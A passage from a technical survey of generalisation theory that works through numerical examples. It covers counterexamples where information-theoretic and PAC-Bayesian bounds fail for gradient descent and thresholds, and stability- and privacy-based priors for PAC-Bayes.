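None of these results covers SGD without added noise. As $\kappa$ grows, all three bounds in the table grow like $\sqrt\kappa$. At $\kappa=10^8$ the stability bound is 2, and the steps must be 10,000 times shorter than at $\kappa=10^4$. The area formula can grow much more slowly, but in least-squares regression it still grows without limit, like $\ln\kappa$.

The noise in the numerical example is also not negligible. For a network with a million weights, each step adds a noise vector of length about 0.01, while the gradient moves the weights by at most 0.000005. The noise mostly cancels over many steps, but the proofs rely on it at every step.

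SGD's random choice of examples cannot replace the added noise in these proofs. From a fixed starting point, $T$ steps on single examples can reach at most $n^T$ different weight vectors, and a continuous prior assigns that finite set probability zero. Harel and colleagues add that SGD's noise varies in strength across directions and may be absent in some. *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) proves that adding Gaussian noise only to the final weights does not solve the problem in general.

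The formulas may still be useful as a guide. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) applies an SGLD bound to image generators trained with Adam, a variant of SGD, and replaces $\kappa$ with the batch size divided by the step size. The bound was orders of magnitude larger than the measured gap, but the results suggest that gradient norms are a useful indicator of generalisation. Maurer and colleagues also report preliminary experiments in which their calibrated bounds appear to carry over to SGD, and they call for further tests.

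## Learning problems on which PAC-Bayesian and information bounds fail

The analyses of SGLD depend on noise at every step, but gradient descent without noise still learns a large family of convex problems at the best possible rate. Uniform stability proves this, but mutual information, CMI and the standard PAC-Bayesian bounds do not. For the simpler task of finding a threshold on a line, PAC-Bayesian bounds fail for every learner, while CMI succeeds.

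### The minimax rate for gradient descent

Let the losses be convex and $L$-Lipschitz on a ball of radius $R$. Full-batch gradient descent starts at the centre, takes $T$ steps of size $\eta$, and returns to the nearest point of the ball whenever a step leaves it. Let $w_S$ minimise the empirical risk and $w^*$ the population risk. Haghifam and colleagues split the average excess risk of the final weights $w_T$ into three parts:

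$$\mathbb{E}\,[R(w_T)-R_S(w_T)]+\mathbb{E}\,[R_S(w_T)-R_S(w_S)]+\mathbb{E}\,[R_S(w_S)-R_S(w^*)].$$

The sum is correct because $w^*$ does not depend on the sample, so $\mathbb{E}\,R_S(w^*)=R(w^*)$. The last part is never positive, since $w_S$ has the lowest empirical risk. The first part is the average generalisation gap, which the stability bound for non-smooth losses limits to $4L^2(\eta\sqrt T+\eta T/n)$. (Returning to the ball never moves two runs further apart.) The second part is the optimisation error, and a standard convergence result limits it to

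$$\frac{R^2}{2\eta T}+\frac{(\ln T+2)\,\eta L^2}{2}.$$

Suppose gradient descent takes $T=n^2$ steps of size $\eta=R/(Ln^{3/2})$. The gap is at most $8LR/\sqrt n$, and the optimisation error is about $LR/(2\sqrt n)$. The excess risk is therefore of order $LR/\sqrt n$, which is the minimax rate and does not depend on the dimension. With $n=10{,}000$ and $L=R=1$, there are $10^8$ steps of size $10^{-6}$, the gap is at most 0.08, and the optimisation error is about 0.005.

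Haghifam and colleagues cite proofs that gradient descent cannot reach the minimax rate with far fewer than $n^2$ steps. They also adapt the information bounds to this setting, bounding the average gap by both $LR\sqrt{2I(W;S)/n}$ and $LR\sqrt{8\,\mathrm{CMI}/n}$. Either bound would give the minimax rate only if its information term stayed below a constant as $n$ grows.

### A linear problem with maximal information

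In the simpler of the two counterexamples, each example is drawn uniformly from $d=2n^2$ unit vectors, each with a 1 in one coordinate and zeros elsewhere. The loss is $-\langle w,z\rangle$, with $w$ in the unit ball. Each gradient step adds $\eta$ times the sample mean to the weights, so after $n^2$ steps they point in the direction of the sample mean and have length one. If no example occurs twice, the weight is $1/\sqrt n$ on each training example's coordinate and zero on all others.

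With $n=10{,}000$ there are 200 million coordinates. The loss is about −0.01 on every training example and 0 on nearly every new one, so the generalisation gap is about 0.01. Replacing one example moves the final weights by at most $\sqrt{2/n}$, so $\gamma$ is at most about 0.014.

However, the weights also reveal the whole training set. In the table of paired examples that defines CMI, one member of each pair has a non-zero weight and the other almost always has a zero, so CMI is within one bit of its maximum, $n\ln2$. The mutual information is about 109,000 nats. The losses lie between −1 and 1, so any bound above 2 is vacuous:

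| Bound on the average gap | Value |
|---|---|
| True gap | 0.010 |
| Uniform stability, calculated for this problem | 0.014 |
| CMI, for all coin tosses or for one at a time | 2.4 |
| Single-example information | 4.5 |
| Mutual information, or PAC-Bayes with the oracle prior | 4.7 |

Versions of CMI that count only the information in the losses also fail, because a loss of −0.01 identifies a training example as clearly as a loss of −1 would. Changing the prior does not help either, because no output has a probability above $e^{-109{,}000}$. For any fixed prior, the divergence therefore exceeds 100,000 on all but a fraction $e^{-9{,}000}$ of samples.

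### Why noise on the final weights does not help

Adding Gaussian noise to the final weights could reduce the information they contain about the training set. As in derandomisation, a bound for gradient descent itself must then include the changes the noise causes in the population risk and the empirical risk. Haghifam and colleagues count both changes in absolute value, because the argument could otherwise become circular. If the noise is so large that the output is independent of the data, the information is zero and the signed changes add up to the generalisation gap we wanted to bound.

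Their second counterexample defeats every noise level. Each example is a string of $d$ fair coin tosses, $z_j\in\{0,1\}$, and the loss is

$$\sum_{j=1}^d z_jw_j^2+c\sum_{j=1}^d z_jw_j+\max(0,w_1,\dots,w_d)$$

with a tiny constant $c$. Gradient descent takes $T=2n^2$ steps, and $d=\tfrac34T\,2^n$, so about $\tfrac34T$ coordinates are zero in every training example. On the other coordinates, the squared term keeps the weights close to zero. On the all-zero coordinates nothing opposes the last term, which pushes them one after another from 0 to $-\eta$. The final weights therefore mark the coordinates that were zero throughout the sample. A training example is zero on all of them, while a new example is 1 on about half.

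With ten training examples, for instance, the problem has 153,600 coordinates. About 150 of them are zero in all ten examples and end with a weight of −0.014. The chance that a new example is zero on all 150 is $2^{-150}$. Adding noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each coordinate raises the population risk by $\tfrac12\sigma^2d$ through the squared term. To keep this increase below 0.005, $\sigma$ must be at most 0.00026, which is 55 times smaller than the magnitude of those 150 weights, so the noise cannot hide them. As $n$ grows, the permitted noise shrinks roughly like $2^{-n/2}$, but the magnitude of these weights shrinks only like $n^{-3/2}$.

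So for every $\sigma$, even one chosen with full knowledge of the distribution, either the information is at least of order $n$, or the noise changes the risk by an amount that does not shrink with $n$. By stability, the generalisation gap of gradient descent without the noise is still of order $1/\sqrt n$.

PAC-Bayesian bounds that use the noisy weights as the posterior and the average posterior as the prior also fail on this problem. Such a bound stays above a constant on a fraction of samples that does not vanish as $n$ grows. Haghifam and colleagues leave open whether other priors would do better, whether adding noise works for smooth or strongly convex losses, and whether noise tailored to the problem would succeed where equal noise in all directions fails.

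### Information that grows with the dimension

Another learner might reach the same accuracy while revealing less. Livni (2024), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, proves a limit that applies to all of them. Suppose that a learner with $n$ examples achieves an average excess risk of at most $\varepsilon<1/54$ on every convex Lipschitz problem in the unit ball. Then on some problem in $d$ dimensions, up to logarithmic factors,

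$$I(W;S)\ge\sum_{i=1}^nI(W;z_i)\ge\text{a constant times}\ \frac{d}{\varepsilon^5n^6}.$$

The proof adapts attacks from differential privacy research that detect whether a particular person's data was used to compute a published result. At the minimax rate, $\varepsilon$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the information is at least of order $d/n^{3.5}$ and the Xu–Raginsky bound is at least of order $\sqrt d/n^{9/4}$.

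Livni writes that this bound exceeds the true excess risk when $d$ is much larger than $n$, but by this formula $d$ has to exceed about $n^{3.5}$. The bound becomes vacuous at about $n^{4.5}$. With 10,000 examples and all constants set to one, these thresholds are $10^{14}$ and $10^{18}$ dimensions. For gradient descent alone, the failure already occurs in the linear problem at $2\times10^8$ dimensions.

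The problem in the proof is easy, yet the mutual information bound fails on it in high enough dimension. The loss is the squared distance $\|w-z\|^2$, and the examples have coordinates $\pm1/\sqrt d$. Expanding the square shows that the gap is $2\langle w,\bar z-\mathbb{E}z\rangle$, where $\bar z$ is the sample mean. For every $w$ in the unit ball, this is at most $2\|\bar z-\mathbb{E}z\|$, whose average is at most $2/\sqrt n$ in any dimension. Uniform convergence therefore holds for this problem, although it fails for convex problems in general.

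### Thresholds on a line

Some learners for convex problems have information of at most about $d$ bits, so the bounds become useful with enough data, but there is no such limit for thresholds. The problem is the same as in the CMI example, except that the inputs are whole numbers from 1 to $N$. The learner that cuts at the leftmost positive training point has an error rate above $\varepsilon$ only if no training point falls in the stretch of probability $\varepsilon$ just above the threshold, which happens with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. With 10,000 examples, the error rate is at most 0.03% for 95% of samples, whatever $N$ is.

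Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, prove that no PAC-Bayesian bound can establish anything similar. Fix the number of examples, any learner, and any level $K$, however large. Then for some $N$ there is a distribution, with labels that follow a threshold exactly, such that for every prior at least one sample in 16 has

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_S\|P)>K\quad\text{or}\quad R(Q_S)>\tfrac14.$$

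The learner may randomise, and the prior may even depend on the distribution.

The proof first uses Ramsey theory, which guarantees regular patterns inside any large enough structure, to find a large set of inputs on which the learner behaves regularly. On this set, the learner's probability of predicting +1 at $x$ is almost exactly determined by the order of the training points, their labels, and the number of training points below $x$. The hard distribution is uniform on this set, with the threshold in the middle.

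On this distribution, an accurate learner must predict +1 rarely at the low end and often at the high end. Its probability of predicting +1 can change only at the $n$ training points, so it must jump by at least about $1/n$ at one of them. That point is equally likely to be anywhere between its neighbours.

Suppose there are $2^b$ possible positions. Binary search can locate the jump from about $n^2\ln b$ predictors drawn from $Q_S$, using the share that answer +1 at each step. The same search on predictors drawn from a fixed prior $P$ rarely finds the right position, because there are too many positions. The divergence for $r$ independent draws is $r$ times the divergence for one, so $\mathrm{KL}(Q_S\|P)$ is at least of order $b/(n^2\ln b)$, which grows without limit as the number of positions does.

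No single distribution is hard for all learners, so Livni and Moran had to construct a separate one for each learner. If the input distribution is known, a learner can restrict itself to 1,000 thresholds that divide the inputs into equally likely parts. A uniform prior on these thresholds gives a divergence of $\ln1{,}000\approx6.9$. With 10,000 examples and an empirical risk of 0.1%, the simplified Seeger–Maurer bound on the error rate is about 0.6%.

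### A stable learner for the same task

The learner that cuts at the leftmost positive point has $\gamma=1$, so the stability bound is vacuous for it too. But we can change the learner. Split the sample into $k$ blocks of $n/k$ examples, fit a threshold to each block, and return one of the $k$ thresholds at random. Replacing a training example affects only one block, which the learner chooses with probability $1/k$. The expected 0–1 loss on any example therefore changes by at most $1/k$, so

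$$\gamma\le\frac1k.$$

This argument does not use any property of thresholds.

With $n=10{,}000$ and $k=100$, each block has 100 examples and $\gamma\le0.01$. A threshold fitted to one block misclassifies a new example only if that example is the leftmost positive point among all 101 examples, which has probability at most 1/101. The threshold makes no mistakes on its own block, so its average empirical risk on the whole sample is at most 0.98%. Adding $\gamma$ limits the average error rate to about 2% for every $N$ and every distribution. For a high-probability guarantee, the mean-square stability bound adds 12 percentage points at $\delta=0.05$.

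Stability therefore proves that thresholds are learnable, which PAC-Bayesian bounds cannot do for any learner. However, the modified learner has an error rate of about 1%, compared with 0.01% for a threshold fitted to all 10,000 examples. In general, the stability argument bounds the error rate by about $k/n+1/k$. This is smallest at $k=\sqrt n$, where it equals $2/\sqrt n$, while the original learner's error rate is of order $1/n$.

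### Priors that see the paired examples

CMI gives the faster rate without changing the learner, because the leftmost-point learner has a CMI of at most two bits, however large $N$ is. PAC-Bayesian bounds can use the table of paired examples too. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* contains a version in which the prior may depend on the table but not on the coin tosses that select the training sample. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average loss on the unused half exceeds that on the training half by at most

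$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda}{2n}.$$

With 10,000 training examples, a uniform prior over cuts at the table's 20,000 points gives a divergence of 9.9. At $\delta=0.05$ and the best $\lambda$, the bound is 5.1 percentage points for every $N$. This bound does not contradict Livni and Moran's theorem, which covers priors that depend on the distribution but not on the sample.

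This calculation gives a rate of $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$, which sharper versions improve. According to Haghifam and colleagues, later work on CMI and on conditional PAC-Bayesian bounds established optimal rates for classes of finite VC dimension in the realisable case, where some predictor in the class makes no mistakes. But bounds that use the paired table still fail on the convex problems, where the weights reveal nearly every coin toss.

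### Repairs for the convex problems

One repair multiplies the information by the stability coefficient. The usual proof of the information bound applies the change of measure to the loss, whose range $M$ stays the same as $n$ grows. Wang and Mao (2023), in *Sample-Conditioned Hypothesis Stability Sharpens Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, apply it instead to the difference between the losses of two predictors trained on neighbouring samples. For deterministic learners, that difference is at most $\gamma$, and the result is

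$$\big|\mathbb{E}\,[R(W)-R_S(W)]\big|\le\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{I(W;z_i)}.$$

On the linear problem with 10,000 examples, this reduces the single-example bound from 4.5 to 0.063. Wang and Mao also replace $I(W;z_i)$ with a new form of conditional information, which measures how well someone who sees two neighbouring predictors and one example can tell which predictor was trained on it. This information is at most $\ln2$, so the bound is at most $1.18\gamma$, or 0.017.

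The information is still at or near its maximum on this problem, so the improvement comes entirely from $\gamma$. Stability alone gives a slightly better bound, 0.014. The combined bound is more useful when the same proof has to cover learners that are not stable. For instance, if the examples take only two opposite values, the empirical risk minimiser jumps from one end of the ball to the other when the majority changes. Its $\gamma$ is then as large as possible, but its output contains at most one bit, so the combined bound has the correct order, $LR/\sqrt n$.

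For a randomised learner, this form of the bound requires stability for every outcome of its random choices. The block-splitting learner does not meet this requirement, because once it has chosen a block, replacing an example in that block can change the loss from 0 to 1.

A second repair compresses the weights in the proof. Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, project the weights onto a few random directions, add noise or round the result, and map it back to the original space. The bound is a CMI term for the compressed weights plus the change in the average gap due to compression.

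The linear loss $-L\langle w,z\rangle$ shows why this can work. Its gap is $L\langle w,\bar z-\mathbb{E}z\rangle$. Let $\theta$ be a vector of independent standard Gaussians drawn without looking at the data. For any fixed vectors $w$ and $v$, the average of $\langle\theta,w\rangle\langle\theta,v\rangle$ over $\theta$ is $\langle w,v\rangle$, so the single number $\langle\theta,w\rangle$ is enough to preserve the average gap. This number has typical size at most $R$. Adding independent noise of the same size limits the information in it to 0.35 nats in any dimension, and the noise averages out because the loss is linear.

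Sefidgaran and colleagues prove a bound of $8LR/\sqrt n$ for this loss that holds for every learner and every distribution over examples of length at most one. It covers the linear problem above and, up to a constant factor, Livni's squared distance, because the squared lengths in that loss do not affect the gap. It also covers a linear problem studied by Attias and colleagues. They, Sefidgaran and colleagues report, proved in 2024 that every learner with optimal accuracy on this problem has a CMI of order $n$ for some distribution. The bound shrinks more slowly, as $n^{-1/4}$, for generalised linear losses, which form a wider class and need not be convex.

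The difference that compression makes is a signed quantity, and Haghifam and colleagues warned that such quantities could make the argument circular. The new proof avoids this by bounding the difference separately with concentration inequalities. But for linear losses, uniform convergence gives a bound of $LR/\sqrt n$ in a line or two, as it did for the squared distance. With $n=10{,}000$ and $L=R=1$, that bound is 0.01, while the repaired bound is 0.08. The repair shows that an information-based proof is possible on these problems, but it does not improve the guarantee.

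Sefidgaran and colleagues also conclude that generalisation does not require memorising the training data, because the compressed weights have nearly the same average gap and do not let an attacker reliably identify the training examples. But a predictor with a small gap can still be inaccurate, and their theorem does not guarantee that the compressed weights have a low population risk. Attias and colleagues' result is about learners with a low population risk.

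### Worst-case rates and particular data sets

These failures limit what the bounds can prove for all distributions at once. Each failure uses a distribution poorly suited to the learner, and the same learner can have a small bound on other data. In the linear problem, for example, reducing the number of possible examples from 200 million to 20, with the same algorithm, loss and $n=10{,}000$, lowers the mutual information from 109,000 nats to about 85 and the bound from 4.7 to 0.13.

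For thresholds, the failure also requires an enormous range of inputs. The theorem rules out useful bounds for every learner only if $N$ is still huge after we take its logarithm $n$ times. If the inputs are 64-bit numbers, a uniform prior over all $2^{64}$ thresholds gives a divergence of 44.4. With 10,000 examples and no training mistakes, the Seeger–Maurer bound at $\delta=0.05$ is then 0.53% for every distribution on those inputs.

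Livni and Moran call this weak dependence on $N$ perhaps the biggest caveat of their result. They leave open whether some learner has a useful PAC-Bayesian bound with a sample size that grows only like $\log^*N$, the number of times one must take the logarithm of $N$ to reach 1 or less. With base-2 logarithms, $\log^*N$ is 5 for $N=2^{64}$.

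## Using stability inside PAC-Bayesian bounds

A PAC-Bayesian bound is small when the learner's output stays close to a point fixed before seeing the data. A stable learner's average output is such a point. If replacing one example barely changes the weights, they are close to their average on almost every sample. Stability can therefore supply a prior close to the posterior, which is what PAC-Bayesian bounds most often lack.

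### A prior at the average output

The theorem in *PAC-Bayes bounds for stable algorithms with instance-dependent priors* (Rivasplata, Parrado-Hernández and colleagues, 2018) assumes that replacing one example moves the weights by at most $a$, so $\|A(S)-A(S')\|\le a$ for all neighbouring samples $S$ and $S'$. This assumption limits the change in the weights, whereas $\gamma$ limits only the change in the loss. If the loss is $L$-Lipschitz in the weights, the assumption implies $\gamma\le La$.

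The learner adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each weight, which makes the posterior $Q$ a Gaussian centred at $A(S)$. The prior $P$ is a Gaussian of the same width centred at $\mathbb{E}\,A(S)$, the average output over samples. Because the widths are equal, the part of the divergence that grows with the number of weights vanishes, and

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac{\|A(S)-\mathbb{E}\,A(S)\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

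It remains to bound the distance. Reveal the examples one at a time and track the expected output given those seen so far. It starts at $\mathbb{E}\,A(S)$, ends at $A(S)$, and moves by at most $a$ with each example. Each move has mean zero given the earlier examples, so the moves are uncorrelated and their expected squared lengths add up to at most $na^2$. The average distance is therefore at most $\sqrt n\,a$, in any number of dimensions. The distance itself changes by at most $a$ when one example changes, so McDiarmid's inequality shows that with probability at least $1-\delta$

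$$\|A(S)-\mathbb{E}\,A(S)\|\le\sqrt n\,a\left(1+\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln\tfrac1\delta}\right).$$

Combining this with a version of the Seeger–Maurer bound gives, with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(R_S(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big)\le\frac1n\left[\frac{na^2}{2\sigma^2}\left(1+\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln\tfrac1\delta}\right)^2+\ln\frac{n+1}{\delta}\right].$$

We cannot compute this prior, because $\mathbb{E}\,A(S)$ is an average over samples from the unknown distribution $D$. It is still valid, because it depends on $D$, $n$ and the algorithm but not on the observed sample. We also don't need to know where the prior lies, since only the distance appears in the bound. The oracle prior is likewise valid but impossible to compute. It would make the average divergence even smaller, but it is a mixture of Gaussians, so the divergence has no simple formula.

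### How much noise to add

Suppose the inputs $x$ have length one, the labels are $y=\pm1$, and the learner returns $w=\frac1{2n}\sum_iy_ix_i$ and predicts the sign of $\langle w,x\rangle$. Changing one example moves $w$ by at most $1/n$. Stability alone gives a vacuous bound for this classifier under the 0–1 loss, but the theorem applies to that loss directly when noise is added to $w$. With $\delta=0.025$, which gives 95% confidence overall, the divergence is at most about $2.8/(n\sigma^2)$. For $\sigma=0.01$, this bound on the divergence is 28 with 1,000 examples, 2.8 with 10,000 and 0.28 with 100,000.

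The noise shifts the score on each input by a one-dimensional Gaussian of width $\sigma$, however many weights there are. If $y\langle w,x\rangle=0.1$, the probability that the noisy classifier is wrong equals the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds $0.1/\sigma$. The table assumes that all 10,000 training examples have $y\langle w,x\rangle=0.1$.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Limit on KL | Empirical risk with noise | Bound on population risk |
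|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 278 | 0% | 2.9% |
| 0.01 | 2.8 | 0% | 0.16% |
| 0.02 | 0.70 | under 0.0001% | 0.14% |
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 15.9% | 17.8% |

Adding noise reduces the divergence but makes the classifier err more on its own training data. Once the divergence is well below the logarithmic term, which is 12.9 here, more noise increases the training error while barely reducing the sum of the two terms. The tradeoff is worse in a model where noise in every direction matters, because with $d$ weights, an $L$-Lipschitz loss can rise by as much as $L\sigma\sqrt d$ on average.

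We must also choose $\sigma$ before seeing the data, or accept a looser bound if we try several values. Rivasplata and colleagues divide $\delta$ by $\tau(\tau+1)$ if their search evaluates the bound $\tau$ times. A thousand evaluations add about 14 to the logarithmic term.

### When this beats a prior at the origin

A Gaussian prior centred at zero does not require stability, and the divergence from it is $\|w\|^2/2\sigma^2$. In the example $\|w\|$ is at least 0.1, so at $\sigma=0.02$ the divergence is at least 12.5 and the bound is at least 0.25%, compared with 0.14% for the prior centred at the average output. For linear classifiers, the prior at zero also lets us tune $\sigma$ without adding a penalty to the bound. Rescaling all the weights leaves the predictions unchanged, so noise of width $\sigma$ around $w$ is equivalent to noise of width 1 around $w/\sigma$, and the same prior works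 for every $\sigma$.

Stability therefore helps when $\sqrt n\,a$ is well below the length of the weight vector. For a learner with penalty $\tfrac\mu2\|w\|^2$, the earlier stability proof gives $a\le2L/(\mu n)$. With $\mu=2L/(B\sqrt n)$, which gave the best excess-risk guarantee, the resulting bound on $\sqrt n\,a$ is $B$, the radius of the ball that contains the weights. The theorem then gives no better guarantee than a prior at the origin, and a stronger penalty is needed to improve on it.

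Experiments by Rivasplata and colleagues fit this. They trained support vector machines (linear classifiers with a hinge loss and a penalty, here on non-linear features) with 49 combinations of penalty and feature settings. On a data set of 768 examples, their bound was tighter than the one with a prior at the origin for nearly all the strongly penalised settings. On a data set of 7,200 examples, it was tighter for only part of the range, and with weak penalties it became loose. Older stability bounds based on the hinge loss were trivial almost everywhere, and Rivasplata and colleagues describe theirs as apparently the first stability-based bound to reach non-trivial values.

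Combining stability with PAC-Bayes gives a numerical bound, but it adds a requirement to each. PAC-Bayes then needs a proven limit $a$ on how far the weights move, and stability needs added noise. Rivasplata and colleagues left it as an open problem to prove such a limit for neural networks trained by SGD. The difficulty is the same as in bounding $\gamma$ without convexity.

The factor $na^2$ is also a worst case over data sets. Maurer (2024), in *Generalization of Hamiltonian algorithms*, replaces it with the actual variance of the output, $V=\mathbb{E}\,\|A(S)-\mathbb{E}\,A(S)\|^2$. If $\sigma^2\ge12na^2$, a single predictor drawn from $Q$ has, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample and the draw, a gap of at most

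$$\sqrt{\frac{3V/\sigma^2+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

In the example, $V$ is at most $1/(4n)$, and the bound is 1.7 percentage points at $\sigma=0.05$ and $\delta=0.05$. However, the condition on $\sigma$ rules out values below 0.035, including the best one in the table. Using an unusually small variance also requires some knowledge of the data, because $V$ depends on the unknown distribution.

### Priors shaped by the training data

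Another way to use stability is to let the prior depend on the training sample, but only weakly. (The simpler alternative, training the prior on examples held out from the bound, gives up part of the data.) *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) identifies what such a prior costs. Write $P_S$ for a prior computed from the sample. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $Q$,

$$\lambda[R(Q)-R_S(Q)]\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_S)+\ln\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P_S}e^{\lambda[R(w)-R_S(w)]}+\ln\frac1\delta.$$

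For a fixed prior, exchanging the two averages shows that the middle term is at most $\lambda^2M^2/8n$. If the prior depends on the sample, we cannot exchange the averages and must use stability to bound the term instead.

A Gibbs posterior with a small parameter $\lambda_0$ is a convenient prior of this kind, since replacing one example changes its exponent by at most $\lambda_0M/n$. Maurer uses this to bound the middle term by $(\lambda+2\lambda_0)^2M^2/8n$. With $n=50{,}000$, $M=1$, $\lambda=10{,}000$ and $\lambda_0=500$, using all the training data to shape the prior adds only about half a percentage point to the bound on the gap. $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_S)$ is still hard to compute, because the normalising constant of a Gibbs posterior over network weights is intractable.

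Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, choose the prior with a differentially private algorithm. Their proof uses the approximate max-information between the sample and the algorithm's output $W$. This is the smallest $k$ such that, for every event $E$ and an independent sample $S'$,

$$\Pr[(S,W)\in E]\le e^k\,\Pr[(S',W)\in E]+\alpha.$$

Let $E$ be the event that the PAC-Bayesian bound fails when $W$ determines the prior. On an independent sample the prior is valid, so $E$ has probability at most $\delta'$, which we can choose. On the actual sample, its probability is at most $e^k\delta'+\alpha$. Setting $\alpha=\delta/2$ and $\delta'=e^{-k}\delta/2$ makes this equal to $\delta$. The only change to the bound is that $\ln(1/\delta')=k+\ln(2/\delta)$, so the max-information $k$ is added to the KL divergence. Ordinary mutual information would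 not be enough, as *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* notes, because it can be small even when failures that are rare on an independent sample are too likely on the actual one.

An earlier theorem by Dwork and colleagues limits $k$ for $\varepsilon$-differentially private algorithms. With it, Dziugaite and Roy obtain for losses between 0 and 1

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(R_S(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_S)+\ln(4\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

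With 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the price of looking at the data is equivalent to 6 extra nats of divergence for $\varepsilon=0.01$, 283 for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and about 25,000 for $\varepsilon=1$. The term $\varepsilon^2/2$ does not shrink with $n$, so more data reduce it only if we also tighten the privacy. (A simpler version of the theorem in *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound* (2017) charges about $2\varepsilon^2$, four times as much.)

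Their prior is a Gaussian centred on one sample from a Gibbs posterior, which is private with $\varepsilon=2\lambda M/n$. A second stage of training then produces the posterior at a larger $\lambda$. They compare the result with a bound by Lever and colleagues, whose prior is a Gibbs distribution that uses the population risk instead of the empirical risk. Like the prior centred on the average output, that prior depends on the distribution but not on the sample. However, Lever and colleagues replace the divergence with an upper limit that is the same for all distributions at a given $\lambda$, so it is the same for true labels as for random ones.

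On MNIST, with $\lambda=1{,}000$ for the prior, the results were as follows.

| $\lambda$ for the posterior | Test error | Private prior | Lever and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 12% | 21% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 7% | 35% | vacuous |
| 100,000 | 6% | 65% | vacuous |

The private prior does better because its bound keeps the actual divergence. These numbers are not proven guarantees, though, because exact sampling from the Gibbs posterior is infeasible and Dziugaite and Roy used SGLD instead. They prove that the bound still holds, with an extra term, if the prior mean is close to a private one, but nobody could check in practice how close SGLD's output was.

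### Private SGD as the source of the prior

Differentially private SGD avoids that gap by making each step private. It clips each example's gradient to a maximum length $\zeta$, sums the gradients in a batch, and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s\zeta$ to each coordinate of the sum. But it satisfies only approximate differential privacy, with some additive probability $\delta_0$, so the theorem of Dwork and colleagues does not apply.

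*From Privacy to Generalization* (Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia, 2026) supplies the missing bounds on max-information, with explicit constants. It improves the bound for pure privacy by reducing the leading term from $n\varepsilon^2/2$ to $n\varepsilon^2/8$. In the example with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound falls from 283 nats to 93. For approximate privacy, it proves that no finite bound in terms of the privacy parameters exists when $\alpha<n\delta_0$. With 50,000 examples and $\alpha=0.025$, $\delta_0$ must therefore be at most $5\times10^{-7}$ for such a bound to exist.

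A sharper bound covers runs that use each example once. With $T$ batches of size $m$, $\nu=m/4s^2$ and $\ell_\alpha=\ln(1/\alpha)$, the max-information is at most

$$4T\nu+2\big(\nu+\sqrt{\nu^2+\nu}\big)\ell_\alpha+2\sqrt{(4\nu^2+2\nu)T\ell_\alpha}.$$

For 500 batches of 100 examples and $s=10$, this is about 580 nats, or 0.012 per example. Ten times as many batches raise it to about 5,200 nats, or 0.010 per example, so the penalty per example hardly shrinks with more data. Increasing the noise to $s=100$ reduces the first figure to 12 nats. But even at $s=10$, the noise vector for a network with a million weights is about 100 times longer than the largest possible sum of clipped gradients.

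For runs with several passes and random batches, Lampert and colleagues use a more general bound based on Rényi differential privacy, a variant suited to repeated noisy steps. They then train a posterior around the private prior on the same data. The table gives the results.

| Data and number of weights | Training error, private prior | Bound, fixed prior | Bound, private prior |
|---|---|---|---|
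| MNIST, 1.2 million | 14.4% | 32.5% | 23.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 9,946 | 53.4% | 73.8% | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 5.9 million | 62.9% | vacuous | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 13.2 million | 64.8% | vacuous | 75.7% |

Unlike the MNIST numbers from SGLD, these apply to the algorithm as it was run, without assuming convergence. But they are weak. Guessing among ten labels has an error rate of 90%, and training error makes up most of each CIFAR-10 bound. Lampert and colleagues caution against using such bounds as a guide for practitioners. In their analysis, the most promising way to guarantee generalisation is stronger privacy rather than more data alone.

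### PAC-Bayes for SGD's random choices

SGD without added noise is still random, because it picks examples at random. *A PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Randomized Learning with Application to Stochastic Gradient Descent* (London, 2017) puts the prior and posterior on the sequence of picks instead of on the weights. The prior is uniform over all $n^T$ sequences. The posterior can favour some examples over others and may depend on the data. Using sequences avoids the infinite divergence that a continuous prior over weights would cause.

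For a fixed sequence, however, the final weights still depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to their losses. Stability fills this gap. Let $\omega$ be the most that changing one of the $T$ picks can change the loss on any example. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over samples, for every posterior $Q$ over sequences, the gap averaged over $Q$ is at most

$$\gamma+\sqrt{2\Big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac2\delta\Big)\Big(\frac{(M+2n\gamma)^2}{n}+4T\omega^2\Big)}.$$

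The last bracket has the form of McDiarmid's inequality, where changing one of the $n$ examples changes the gap by at most $2\gamma+M/n$ and changing one of the $T$ picks changes it by at most $2\omega$. Ordinary stability bounds do not assume a limit on $\omega$. London proves $\gamma\le2L^2/(\mu n)$ and $\omega\le2L^2/(\mu T)$ for smooth, strongly convex losses and suitably decreasing step sizes. With uniform picks, the divergence is zero and the bound is of order $1/\sqrt n$ when $T$ is proportional to $n$.

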